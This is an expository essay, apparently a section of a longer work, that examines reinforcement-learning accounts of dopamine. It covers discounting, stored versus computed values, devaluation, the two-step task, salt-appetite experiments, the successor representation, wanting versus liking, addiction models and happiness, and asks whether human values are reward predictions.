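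The researchers recorded 43 neurons in both tasks on the same day, and the two estimates of each neuron's discount factor correlated at 0.45. This correlation is moderate but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0013). Because the tasks were so different, it suggests that a neuron's horizon is partly a fixed property of the cell, perhaps one that depends on the circuit that Campbell and colleagues studied.

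Several discount factors also let the brain recover *when* a reward is due. For a single predictor with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 one step away and a reward of 11.1 two steps away both have a value of about 9. A second predictor with γ = 0.5 gives them different values, 5 and 2.8. Changing the size of a reward multiplies both predictions by the same factor, so their ratio depends only on the delay. Masset and colleagues used this principle to estimate, from the bursts at the odour, how long the mouse would have to wait.

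Sousa's experiments varied both the delay and the amount of reward. Six mice smelled four odours that predicted the same amount of water after 0, 1.5, 3 or 6 seconds, and a fifth that predicted a varying amount, with the same average, after 3 seconds. For each odour, Sousa reconstructed a map of how much water was likely to come and when, using 450 milliseconds of activity in 43 dopamine neurons. The neurons' optimism at the time of the reward was already visible in their response to the odour, once Sousa had corrected for their different discount factors. This matters because information about risk is of little use to an animal if it arrives only with the outcome.

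The discount factors were somewhat flexible. When Sousa dropped the odour with the longest delay, the neurons began to discount more steeply, as expected if the brain concentrates its limited capacity on the delays that occur. Dropping the odour with the shortest delay had no significant effect.

These maps rest on a small sample. According to the supplement to the published version, *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025), two of the six mice supplied 29 of the 43 neurons. Five neurons had estimated discount factors reliably above 1, which would mean that they encoded a higher value for water the later it came. Sousa suspects this was because three of the five had no zero-delay trials, and the anomaly disappeared when another response was substituted for the missing zero-delay response. The map also treats amount and delay as independent for each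 odour. They were independent in the experiment, so nobody knows yet whether these neurons could represent a situation in which larger rewards also come later.

It is unclear how closely the neurons' time horizons relate to the mice's behavior. Sousa found that on trials when the mice began licking early, the reconstructed time of the water was also earlier. Masset and colleagues found no correlation between the discounting of individual neurons and the discounting implied by the animals' licking. The first test follows changes from trial to trial and the second compares neurons, but a theory that explains people's impatience by their dopamine neurons would need the second kind of link as well.

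Part of the variety may depend on which part of the striatum receives the dopamine. In rats, the reward time horizon is longest in the ventral striatum, shorter in the dorsomedial part and shortest in the dorsolateral part, according to *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*. In *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, Kato and Morita (2025) instead attribute such regional differences to learned values decaying at different rates, so a region could appear to have a short horizon because its values decay quickly.

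All the delays in the two mouse odour experiments were under ten seconds. For a reward an hour away to keep half its value, γ would have to be about 0.9998 per second, which over ten seconds would be indistinguishable from no discounting. Some neurons may therefore have much longer time horizons, but these experiments cannot show that, and the gap between seconds and decades remains a problem for claim (c).

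### What happens to "the" value function

If the brain does hold a family of predictions that differ in optimism and horizon, each one has a definite learning rule and, with enough experience, converges on a definite quantity. But it is hard to say which of them is *the* value of a situation.

The average of the predictors is generally not a value function in the standard sense. Take the predictors with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.3 again and a reward of 10. Their average is 6 one step away and (8.1 + 0.9)/2 = 4.5 two steps away. Under the Bellman equation, each step back from the reward must multiply the value by the same factor. The first step multiplies 10 by 0.6, so the second should give 3.6. A brain that used the average for its choices would still have to train the predictors separately and combine them afterwards.

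*Reward Bases* proposes that the brain keeps separate predictions for different types of reward, such as food and water, and weights them by current need, which would let an animal adjust at once when it becomes thirsty. It presents preliminary evidence that some dopamine neurons signal prediction errors for one type of reward more than for another. If this is right, the dopamine signal is more specific to the type of reward than the 1997 recordings suggested, and the brain may not need to convert different rewards into a common currency until it has to choose between them.

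The difficulty for claim (c) is that a person's choices depend as much on how the brain combines the predictions as on the predictions themselves. Two people who have learned the same things could have the same two predictors but weight them differently. The first gives them equal weight and takes £10 today, because £15 tomorrow is worth only £9 to him. The second gives the patient predictor nine tenths of the weight, so £15 tomorrow is worth 15 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3) = £12.60 to her, and she waits. Most people would say that the two differ in how much they value the future, but they differ only in the weights, which are not predictions. Lowet and Sousa both leave open how the brain gets from many predictions to one choice, so a defender of claim (c) cannot yet say where the weights come from, or whether to count them among a person's values.

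## Stored values and values worked out at the moment of choice

All the predictors described so far learn a number from past rewards and keep it. This *stored value* is quick to look up, but it becomes outdated when the world or the animal's needs change. The animal can instead work out a *computed value* when it has to choose, using what it knows about what leads to what. Researchers usually call the first method "model-free" and the second "model-based".

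Suppose the cook from the vegetables example hears from a neighbour that the gas is off. Her stored value for the raw vegetables is still 6.2, so she starts chopping. Chopping doesn't correct that value, because it leads to chopped vegetables, whose stored value is still 8, and the error is −1 + 0.9 × 8 − 6.2 = 0. The stored value of the chopped vegetables falls only when she fails to cook them, and that of the raw vegetables only the next time she chops. If she instead computes the value of chopping when she chooses, she can use the neighbour's news immediately. Without gas there will be no meal, so chopping is worth −1 and she eats the biscuit.

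Computing values takes effort, though. With three possible actions at each step, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans of ten steps. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that stored values, by contrast, are available at once but take a lot of experience to learn, because early on the learner corrects one poor estimate with another. A brain therefore has reason to use both methods. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* models the choice between them as a trade of time for accuracy. Computed values can also train stored ones, either during rest or sleep or through the prediction error itself, as in the dual-process account of dopamine ramps.

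### Making a food unpleasant

*Outcome devaluation* is the classic test of which method an animal is using. As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), a hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then take the lever away and either let the rat eat pellets until it is full or make it ill after it eats them. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing it no longer delivers anything, so the rat can't learn from the test itself.

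If a pellet was worth 1 and γ is 0.9, pressing the lever has a stored value of 0.9. The illness doesn't change that number, because the rat hasn't pressed the lever since. A rat that works out the value when it chooses will combine "pressing brings pellets" with "pellets are now worth −1" and get −0.9. After moderate training, rats press less once they've been made ill, so they must be using some knowledge of what the lever brings. Psychologists call this *goal-directed* behaviour. After extensive training, rats keep pressing, which psychologists call a *habit*.

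Many experiments on rats have reproduced this shift, but it is not universal. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* found that rats were sensitive to devaluation after moderate training but not after limited or extended training. The rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* responded less for alcohol when they had just had access to it, even after at least 100 training sessions.

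An overtrained rat may press because of a stored value, but a bare tendency to press would produce the same behaviour. So would action prediction errors, which strengthen whatever an animal usually does. Dayan and Berridge suggest another possibility, that the rat still predicts an outcome but in less and less detail. If long training reduces the prediction from "these pellets" to "tasty food", making the pellets unpleasant will have little effect on how much the rat presses.

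The overtraining effect has replicated poorly in people. A 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, with 31 participants, is the main positive result. People pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack, then ate one kind until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, while those with three days did not. De Wit and colleagues then failed five times to produce habits by overtraining. Two of their experiments repeated the snack task, in two others people avoided electric shocks or loud noises, and one used a task that measures slips of action.

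Two later replications of the snack experiment also found no effect of training, but many participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack even after one day of training. The replicators suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that extra training has no further effect. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. Participants knew that nobody would make them eat the snacks they earned, so some may have wanted them for later.

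To test this, they replaced the snacks with money and turned one of the rewards into a loss. Among 107 students, three days of training did not produce significantly more habitual pressing than one day. Of the 52 students trained for three days, 40 clearly adjusted to the change, compared with 31 of the 55 trained for one day, which is the opposite of what habit theory predicts. Students who adjusted less tended to rate the devalued outcome as less unpleasant, and the two snack replications showed a similar link. So at least some of the students who seemed to act out of habit were probably pursuing something they still wanted.

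None of this shows that people lack habits. Three days of pressing keys is far less practice than years of driving the same route, and people in a laboratory usually have time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which participants gave the trained response when they had to respond very fast, but chose correctly when they had longer to prepare.

### One trial of the two-step task

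Devaluation gives an experimenter one chance to detect an animal using an outdated value. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) presents a task that gives many such chances with people. On each trial, a person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. (The colours here are only for illustration.) Each screen offers two more symbols, and each of these has its own slowly changing chance of paying out.

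Suppose someone picks A, lands on the blue screen by a rare transition, picks a symbol there and wins. Should she pick A again? Let every value start at 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.5. A learner that credits the first choice with the final payout raises the stored value of A to 0.75 and leaves B at 0.5, so it picks A. A planner raises the value of the winning blue symbol to 0.75 and then works out what each first choice is worth:

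A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The planner switches to B, because B is the better way to reach the blue screen. After a common transition, the two methods agree.

| Last trial | Stored value favours | Computed value favours |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeating the first choice | Repeating it |
| Common transition, no win | Switching | Switching |
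| Rare transition, win | Repeating it | Switching |
| Rare transition, no win | Switching | Repeating it |

Seventeen people each completed about 200 trials, and their choices showed both patterns. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but this effect was smaller when the win followed a rare transition. In the model that fitted best, the stored value had a median weight of 61% and the computed value 39%. Brain scans showed a similar mixture in the ventral striatum, where Daw and colleagues had expected the signal to reflect errors based on stored values alone. The computed value contributed more to this signal in people whose choices involved more planning.

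Other researchers have since questioned almost every step in the inference from these choices to two systems. Planning hardly improves results in this task. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated both kinds of learner and found that the planner won on 55.7% of trials and the stored-value learner on 55.8%. They also showed that a learner could imitate planning with a fixed rule such as "after a win on blue, choose B", which it can acquire from stored values without planning. This may happen in people too. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* notes that after long practice, people keep making planning-like choices even during a distracting second task that normally disrupts planning.

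The opposite mistake is also possible, since someone who plans with a wrong picture of the task can seem to rely on stored values. The essay *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes how researchers discovered this by accident. When participants' choices fitted neither method, the researchers replaced the abstract instructions with a story about causes and effects, and all signs of stored values disappeared. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, conclude that well-instructed people mostly plan. The mixture in the brain signal may also be an artefact, because a corrected analysis found no evidence of stored-value errors in the ventral striatum.

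But detailed instructions give people the knowledge that planning requires. Castro Rodrigues (2022) at first left participants to work out the structure of a similar task for themselves, and their early choices fitted stored values. After the task was explained, they planned much more. The two-step task is therefore good evidence that people can compute values when they understand the situation, but much weaker evidence for a fixed mixture of two systems. We can infer little from the 61% figure about people outside the task.

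### A cue for salt

In the devaluation experiment, the rats had a chance to find out that the food was now bad. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, gave rats no such chance. They squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the mouths of 12 rats through a tube, because rats will not usually drink it. Just before each squirt, a metal lever came out of the wall and a sound played. A second lever with a different sound came before sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing.

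The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever. Some pressed themselves against the opposite wall when the salt lever appeared. After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that produce the bodily signals of severe salt deficiency, a condition these animals had never experienced.

The next day, the levers appeared without any squirts. The first time the rats saw the salt lever, they approached it, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although pressing had never brought them anything. One rat went to the spot before the lever had come out. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not simply made the rats more excitable or attracted to levers in general.

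Most of the rats also licked their lips or paws when they saw the salt lever, as rats do when something tastes good. Attraction to something and enjoyment of it can change separately, but here they changed together. When the salty squirts resumed later that day, the rats clearly liked them, but the lever did not become more attractive. A few days after the rats' salt levels had returned to normal, the lever had lost much of its attraction, although they had not tasted the strong solution again in the meantime.

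In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. When salt-deprived rats saw the salt lever, Fos rose sharply in the nucleus accumbens and in the midbrain region that contains many dopamine neurons. According to Dayan and Berridge, salt deprivation alone caused no significant rise in the midbrain region. Fos can't show split-second prediction errors, but these results suggest that the brain's reward circuits respond to the combination of cue and need.

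### What TD learning lacks

Suppose the salty squirt is a reward of −10, so the lever has a stored value of 0.9 × −10 = −9. Between the last training trial and the test, the rat neither saw the lever nor tasted the salt. No prediction error had changed the stored value, so it was still −9 and the rat should have kept away. Under the TD rule, the rat would have needed to taste the salt while in its new condition, probably several times, before the lever became attractive.

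Counting the bodily condition as part of the state doesn't save the rule. "Lever while short of salt" would then be a state the rat had never visited. If its value starts at 0, the rat should ignore the lever, and if the value carries over from the old state, the rat should avoid it. Multiplying stored values by the strength of the need doesn't work either, since −9 times any positive number is still negative.

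Robinson and Berridge use a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* that adds a term for the animal's current condition. In simplified form, the pull of a cue is

r + log κ + γV(s′)

where r is the learned reward and κ (kappa) stands for the bodily state. In the training condition κ is 1, and since log 1 = 0 nothing changes. If r is −2, κ rises to 100 and no further value follows, the pull becomes −2 + 4.6 = +2.6. This describes the reversal, but the same κ would also add 4.6 to the pull of the sugar lever and the useless lever, which did not change. It has to apply to salt alone.

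Dayan and Berridge conclude that the brain needs two things beyond a stored value. The lever must bring to mind the salty taste that is coming, not just how bad it was. The brain must then evaluate that taste according to the body's present need. The second requirement is hard to meet even with planning, because all of the animal's memories of salt are disgusting. The brain must assign a positive value to a taste the animal has never enjoyed, and this depends on how bodily needs determine reward.

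The result may not extend to every kind of choice. Approaching a lever that predicts a taste is a *Pavlovian* response, meaning that a cue triggers the response whether or not the response achieves anything. In some other experiments, rats had learned an action that earned salt, but when newly deprived of salt, they did not perform it until they had tasted salt again. Salt may also be a special case, since evolution could have given rats a built-in response to salt shortage. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that tasting salt normally suppresses rats' dopamine neurons but excites them after salt deprivation. Its authors know of no other food that can switch from punishment to reward in this way.

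Sotala cites an earlier salt experiment to support claim (c), that human values are predictions of reward. He argues that feelings change with the body's needs, as they should if they encode the brain's value function. That is reasonable if the value function includes values computed at the moment of choice. But the salt experiments are not evidence for values that the brain has learned from past reward and stored.

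### Storing where one tends to go

There is a method between storing a value and computing it from scratch. The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores where the agent tends to go separately from how rewarding each place is. For each pair of states, it holds M(s, x), the expected number of visits to x after starting in s, with later visits discounted. The value of s is then

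V(s) = Σ M(s, x) × R(x)

where R(x) is the reward in x and Σ means that one adds up the products for all states.

A simple example has three states, which are a street, a café and a bakery. Someone who walks down the street ends up in the café on 80% of days and in the bakery on 20%, and goes no further. With γ = 0.9, the street's entries in M are 1 for the street itself, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the café and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the bakery. If the reward is 10 in the café, 5 in the bakery and 0 on the street, the street's value is 0.72 × 10 + 0.18 × 5 = 8.1.

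Now suppose he learns that the café has stopped serving food, so its reward is 0. The successor representation immediately gives the street a value of 0.18 × 5 = 0.9, while a plain stored value remains at 8.1. But 0.9 is too low, because it is calculated as if he will still go to the café on most days. If he planned, he would see that he can go to the bakery every day, which makes the street worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If staying at home is worth 3, he would go out after planning but stay in if he relied on the successor representation.

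Suppose instead that the café is as good as ever, but roadworks now send everyone to the bakery.

| What he has learned | Plain stored value | Successor representation | Full planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 8.1 | 8.1 | 9 |
| The café has no food | 8.1 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Every route leads to the bakery | 8.1 | 8.1 | 4.5 |

(The planner starts at 9 because it would go to the café every day.) The successor representation adapts at once to a change in reward but not to a change in which states lead to which. People show a similar weakness. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Momennejad and colleagues found that participants adjusted their choices better when rewards changed than when the paths between states changed. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* proposes that the hippocampus, a brain structure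 important for memory and navigation, learns a representation of this kind, while part of the striatum learns habits.

An agent can learn M with almost the same rule as V. After a step from s to s′, it changes M(s, x) by

α × [1 if s is x, otherwise 0, + γM(s′, x) − M(s, x)]

The term in brackets is a prediction error about places instead of rewards. If dopamine carried such errors, it would respond to surprising neutral events, as it did in Costa and colleagues' rats.

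The successor representation also explains part of the salt experiment. If M from the lever to the salty taste is 0.9, changing the reward of that taste from −10 to +10 changes the lever's value from −9 to +9 and doesn't affect the value of the sugar lever. But the successor representation doesn't explain how the brain arrives at the new reward of +10.

### A change of mind and a habit that survives it

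A woman reads that her favourite chocolate comes from farms that use forced labour, and decides on the spot to stop buying it. She hasn't had a bad experience with the chocolate, and it would taste as good as ever, so a stored value could not have changed. Her decision makes sense if she worked out what buying the chocolate leads to and objected to that. A week later, in a hurry, she puts the same bar in her basket, perhaps because the stored value, which is still high, guided her choice.

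According to claim (b), people hold predictions of reward and choose by them. Her decision to stop fits the second part, if forced labour counts as a negative reward for her. It does not fit the first part, because she did not hold the prediction before she read the article. She worked it out from a new fact and things she already cared about. The bar in the basket may be there because of an old stored value, or because of a habit that involves no value.

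A defender of claim (c) now has to say which of the two is the woman's value. Most people, probably including the woman herself, would pick the one behind the decision and call the other a slip. But if values are whatever predictions the brain has learned from reward, the old one fits that definition better. The defender could reply that computed predictions count too, but then a person's values can change whenever she learns a fact, even if what she ultimately cares about stays the same.

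### Harmful acts and harmful outcomes

Fiery Cushman applied the distinction to morality in *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013). Many people would divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Either action kills one person and saves five, so a value computed only from the number of deaths is the same for both. Cushman proposes that pushing someone also has a negative stored value, because pushing other children led to scoldings and tears, while pulling a switch has no such history. Crockett's *Models of morality* (2013) similarly links computed values to consequentialism, which judges an act by its outcomes, and stored values to deontology, which judges the act itself.

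Part of the evidence comes from an experiment that Cushman and colleagues published the year before. They asked people to perform pretend violence, such as hitting a fake leg with a hammer or firing a fake gun at the experimenter. Although participants knew that nobody could get hurt, they showed more stress, measured by the narrowing of their blood vessels, than when they watched someone else do the same things or made similar nonviolent movements themselves. Since watchers could imagine the injury just as well, the stress seems to come from performing the act. But stress is not a moral judgment, and the experiment doesn't show that past punishment caused it.

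Alisabeth Ayars develops these objections in *Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Explain Deontological Moral Judgments?* (2016). People learn to dislike many actions, such as touching a hot stove, without thinking them wrong, so a moral judgment must involve something more than a negative stored value. There is also little evidence that people with different histories of reward and punishment make different moral judgments, though the theory implies that they should. And people judge harm more severely when it is intended, which the theory can explain only by adding unsupported assumptions.

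Crockett adds a third system, a Pavlovian one that responds reflexively to rewards and punishments. Reluctance to push a man off a bridge could come from this system rather than from a stored value for pushing. In the salt experiment, a Pavlovian response changed as soon as the expected outcome became desirable, so even reflexive reluctance may depend on what a person expects an act to cause. In that case, the distinction between judging acts and judging outcomes would not match the distinction between stored and computed values.

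## Wanting, liking and emotion

In the salt experiment, the rats' attraction to the lever and their enjoyment of the salt changed together, but one can also change without the other. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued since 1989 that the two depend on different brain systems. They use *wanting* for an animal's attraction to a reward or its cue, and *liking* for the pleasure of receiving the reward. Wanting in this sense differs from a considered wish, since a smoker who sincerely wishes to quit can still feel drawn to a cigarette. It is sometimes unconscious.

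### Pleasure without dopamine

A rat's face gives some indication of whether it likes a taste. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as apes and human infants do. In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine produced pleasure, so rats without it should lick their lips less. Robinson and Berridge recall believing this too in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). But rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in their striatum reacted normally to a sweet solution in the mouth, although they never ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord. Stimulating the dopamine system made other rats pursue food more, but they showed no more signs of enjoying it.

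Studies of people support the same conclusion. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them.

Liking seems to depend more on opioids, the brain's own morphine-like chemicals. In 2005, Susana Peciña and Berridge injected an opioid drug into different parts of the nucleus accumbens in rats. The drug made the rats show more enjoyment of sugar only at a site of about one cubic millimetre. In neighbouring parts, it made them eat more without enjoying the sugar more. All these experiments concern tastes, and the same split between wanting and liking may not hold for music or a friend's company.

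### Which of the two a value function describes

The value function matches wanting more closely than liking. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, points out that an action leading to a state worth much more than the present one has what Robinson and Berridge call incentive salience, their technical term for wanting. The 6.2 for the raw vegetables would then describe how strongly the cook is drawn to start, and the +10 for eating how much she likes the meal.

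Neither match is exact. Under the TD rule, a burst of dopamine raises a cue's value, so the cue is more attractive the next time it appears. Robinson and Berridge think dopamine also makes the cue more attractive immediately, and that stress or appetite can do the same. If so, wanting would be a learned value adjusted for the animal's current state.

An experiment with rats poses a bigger problem for the match between liking and reward. Researchers stimulated the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, when rats encountered a rod that gave them mildly painful shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but these rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although this stimulation does not increase liking. The stimulation may have acted as a reward that outweighed the pain, which would mean that reward in the mathematical sense is not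 pleasure. Or it may have directly increased the rats' attraction to the rod, as Robinson and Berridge think. The rats would then have wanted the rod without predicting any reward from it.

People can also pursue things they don't consciously want. Robinson and Berridge describe cocaine users who could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users felt no effect from either and often insisted they were sampling both equally, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. A stored prediction of reward could explain this, but claim (c) requires calling that prediction one of the users' values, which would be odd.

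### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

Addiction is a good test of the value function because it seems to inflate wanting so much. Redish started from the fact that learning under the TD rule stops once the value matches the reward. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine chemically, however well the user predicted the dose. Redish therefore added a drug effect, D, to the prediction error. In slightly simplified form, his rule is

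δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

where "max" means the larger of the two quantities in the brackets.

Suppose a cue leads to a drug with an ordinary reward of 1 and a D of 0.1, nothing follows the drug, and the learning rate is 0.5. Under Redish's rule, the error can never fall below 0.1, so once the cue's value has passed 1, every dose raises it by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If D were simply added to the error, the value would stop rising at 1.1, because 1 − 1.1 + 0.1 = 0, and the drug would be equivalent to a slightly larger reward.

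| Number of rewards or doses | Value of a cue for a natural reward | Value if D is only added | Value under Redish's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 5.83 |

Redish himself thought it very unlikely that the value really grows without limit. The brain may respond less to dopamine after heavy use. If each dose weakens the response by 1%, all the later increases add up to at most about 100 times the first, or 5 in this example.

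The model explains why users remain sensitive to alternatives, but less and less. A large enough payment can still outweigh a drug cue with a value of 1.33, but a cue with a value of 5.83 requires a much larger payment. This fits the finding that people choose cocaine less often when they are offered more money instead, and it would explain why treatment programmes that pay people to stay off drugs are only partly effective.

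The model also predicts that blocking should fail. Even if a light already fully predicts the drug, the error is still 0.1, so a sound added to the light should gain 0.05 with every dose. Panlilio and colleagues tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found that blocking occurred. Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, cite such results against the model. They also cite evidence that rats press a lever less after a drug dose smaller than expected, which suggests that drugs can produce negative errors.

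Nicotine may be different. *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders as a possible factor* reports a test in which 134 rats could press a lever to turn on the added cue. When the reward had been food, 59% of the rats' presses were on that lever if blocking was expected, and 69% if it was not. The nicotine group showed no significant difference. Redish predicted this result, but failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one, and the effect with food was only moderate.

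Later modellers tried to keep the basic idea and allow for blocking. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) adds a reward threshold that rises with long drug use. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* divides decisions into abstract and more detailed levels. Bad consequences can deter a new user, whose abstract level is still in control, but after long use a strong preference for the drug at the lower levels persists despite them. In this model, one person has two conflicting values for the same drug.

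### What animals choose, and what their dopamine does

The rats in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* preferred water sweetened with saccharin to cocaine, although cocaine raises dopamine in the ventral striatum far more than sweet tastes do. This counts against the idea that a drug's value keeps growing, because animals with enough experience should then come to prefer the drug to most natural rewards.

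*Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards* (Pascoli, Python and colleagues, 2026) measured dopamine in mice that could earn either a drop of fat solution or a brief stimulation of their dopamine neurons. As the mice learned, the dopamine response to receiving the fat disappeared, while the response to the stimulation persisted. Redish's model assumes this difference. Yet only 19% of the 68 mice preferred the stimulation, while 40% preferred the fat and 41% had no clear preference.

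How strongly dopamine responded to the cue for one reward compared with the cue for the other predicted which mice would prefer the stimulation (a correlation of 0.55), but the size of the response to the stimulation itself did not. When Pascoli and colleagues lengthened the stimulation from 2 bursts to 30, the response to its cue grew, and about half of the 27 mice they tested switched to it. This gives some support to the second half of claim (b), that animals choose by their predictions, although a correlation can't show that the cue response caused the choice.

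Lehmann and colleagues found no such link. They recorded 21 probable dopamine neurons in rats that had learned one cue for sugar water and another for an opioid. The neurons responded about equally to both cues, although the rats would work harder for the opioid. These neurons also responded more strongly to the sugar cue, and even to a cue that predicted nothing, than neurons in rats that had never had opioids. The opioid seemed to have made the dopamine system more reactive in general, rather than to the opioid cue in particular.

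### Sensitised wanting

That is closer to Robinson and Berridge's own theory of addiction, incentive sensitisation. Repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems more reactive to cues, and the change can last for years. Their wanting grows even if their liking stays the same. In one ten-year study, people who developed an alcohol problem came to want alcohol more and more, while their liking for it remained high and stable. Redish's model places the change in the learned value of each cue, whereas incentive sensitisation places it mainly in the system that turns cues into motivation. The general increase that Lehmann and colleagues found still fits poorly with Robinson and Berridge's theory, because they expect learning to focus the extra wanting on the drug.

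Some observations fit both theories. Flight attendants who smoke usually don't crave a cigarette until near the end of a long flight. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the plane suppresses craving because smokers have learned that they can't smoke there. A discounted value function gives the same result, since the value of a cigarette rises as landing approaches.

Gambling distinguishes the theories better. As *Disordered gambling* notes, Redish's model implies that only drugs can create an addiction, because only drugs supply the chemical boost. Robinson and Berridge also applied incentive sensitisation only to drugs at first, but they now extend it to gambling and other behaviour. Their strongest evidence comes from Parkinson's patients who take medicines that act directly on dopamine receptors. Up to 45% of these patients may develop strong new urges, such as to gamble, shop or binge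 on food. The medicines act continuously, not at the moment of a win, so it is hard to see how they could supply a prediction error for any particular bet. They could still distort learning by masking the dips in dopamine that should follow losses, as Frank and colleagues proposed.

On either theory, a drug may have the highest value or the strongest pull in an addict's life even though the addict wishes it did not. A defender of claim (c) could call this a malfunction, but would then need a standard for a healthy value function other than its own predictions.

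### Happiness and expectations

People can report their feelings in words, which makes it possible to compare those feelings with the quantities in the TD rule. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people choose 150 times between a sure amount of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, participants rated how happy they were at that moment. They started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but they were no happier at the end. An equation based on recent events fitted their ratings much better than their total earnings did:

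Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ fᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ fᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ fᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over all trials j up to the current trial t. CR is the sure amount if the person took it, EV is the average payout of the gamble if the person gambled, and RPE is the actual payout minus that average. The baseline is w₀, and the other weights determine how much each kind of event matters. The forgetting factor f averaged 0.61, so a reward from five trials ago had about 8% (0.61⁵) of its original effect. The equation explained 47% of the variation in a typical participant's ratings.

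Suppose w₂ is 4, w₃ is 6 and there is no forgetting. Someone who accepts an even chance of £2 or nothing has an EV of £1 and gains 4 points of happiness before learning the result. If she then gets nothing, her disappointment (an error of −1) lowers her happiness by 6 points, leaving her 2 points below where she began. Someone facing an even chance of nothing or losing £2 first drops 4 points. If he then gets nothing, his relief (an error of +1) raises his happiness by 6 points, leaving him 2 points above where he began.

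Because w₂ was lower than w₃, high expectations reduced happiness overall once people knew the result. If the two weights were equal, the expectation would cancel out, because w × EV + w × (payout − EV) = w × payout. But in a version with 21 people that hid half of the results, participants were happier after choosing a promising gamble even when they never saw how it turned out. Under the TD rule, a better outlook is itself a positive error when it first appears, so this finding need not mean that people feel value separately from error.

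A third laboratory experiment with 22 people and a phone game with 18,420 players gave the same pattern of weights. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues mostly confirmed the results in a preregistered 2021 replication, the only one listed in FORRT's replication catalogue under *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. The brain evidence is less complete. Activity in the ventral striatum correlated with later happiness, but Rutledge and colleagues found no significant evidence that it mediated the effect of the gambles on people's feelings.

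It is also uncertain whether the relevant errors concern reward. In a later paper, *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge had 75 people choose repeatedly between two cars and learn which was more likely to win. If a win counts as 1, winning with a car that has an 80% chance gives an error of 0.2, however large the prize. A model with errors of this kind explained 58% of the variation in happiness when the chances were stable and 62% when they kept changing, compared with 47% and 51% for the matching model with reward prediction errors. But a simpler model of recent wins and losses did about as well as the first (57% and 63%), so the experiment gives stronger evidence that prize size has little effect on happiness than that expectations have a large one.

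The equation describes quick changes in mood better than lasting ones. *Association of Neural and Emotional Impacts of Reward Prediction Errors* found that prediction errors still affected the moods of people with depression, while the baseline, w₀, varied with the severity of their symptoms. Other people's fortunes also affect happiness. In *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, participants' own winnings accounted for 16–20% of the variation in their happiness, and their partners' winnings for 5–6%.

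The dopamine signal also seems to depend on what might have happened. Kishida and Sands, in *A Dynamic Affective Core to bind the Contents, Context, and Value*, describe dopamine measurements in people playing a stock-market game. When players had bet nearly everything, dopamine rose after better-than-expected results and fell after worse ones. When they had bet less, the response shrank or reversed. A player who bets a tenth of her money before a rise makes a small profit but misses a large one, and the signal seems to combine the two, much as regret does.

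### Emotion as value, as error and as need

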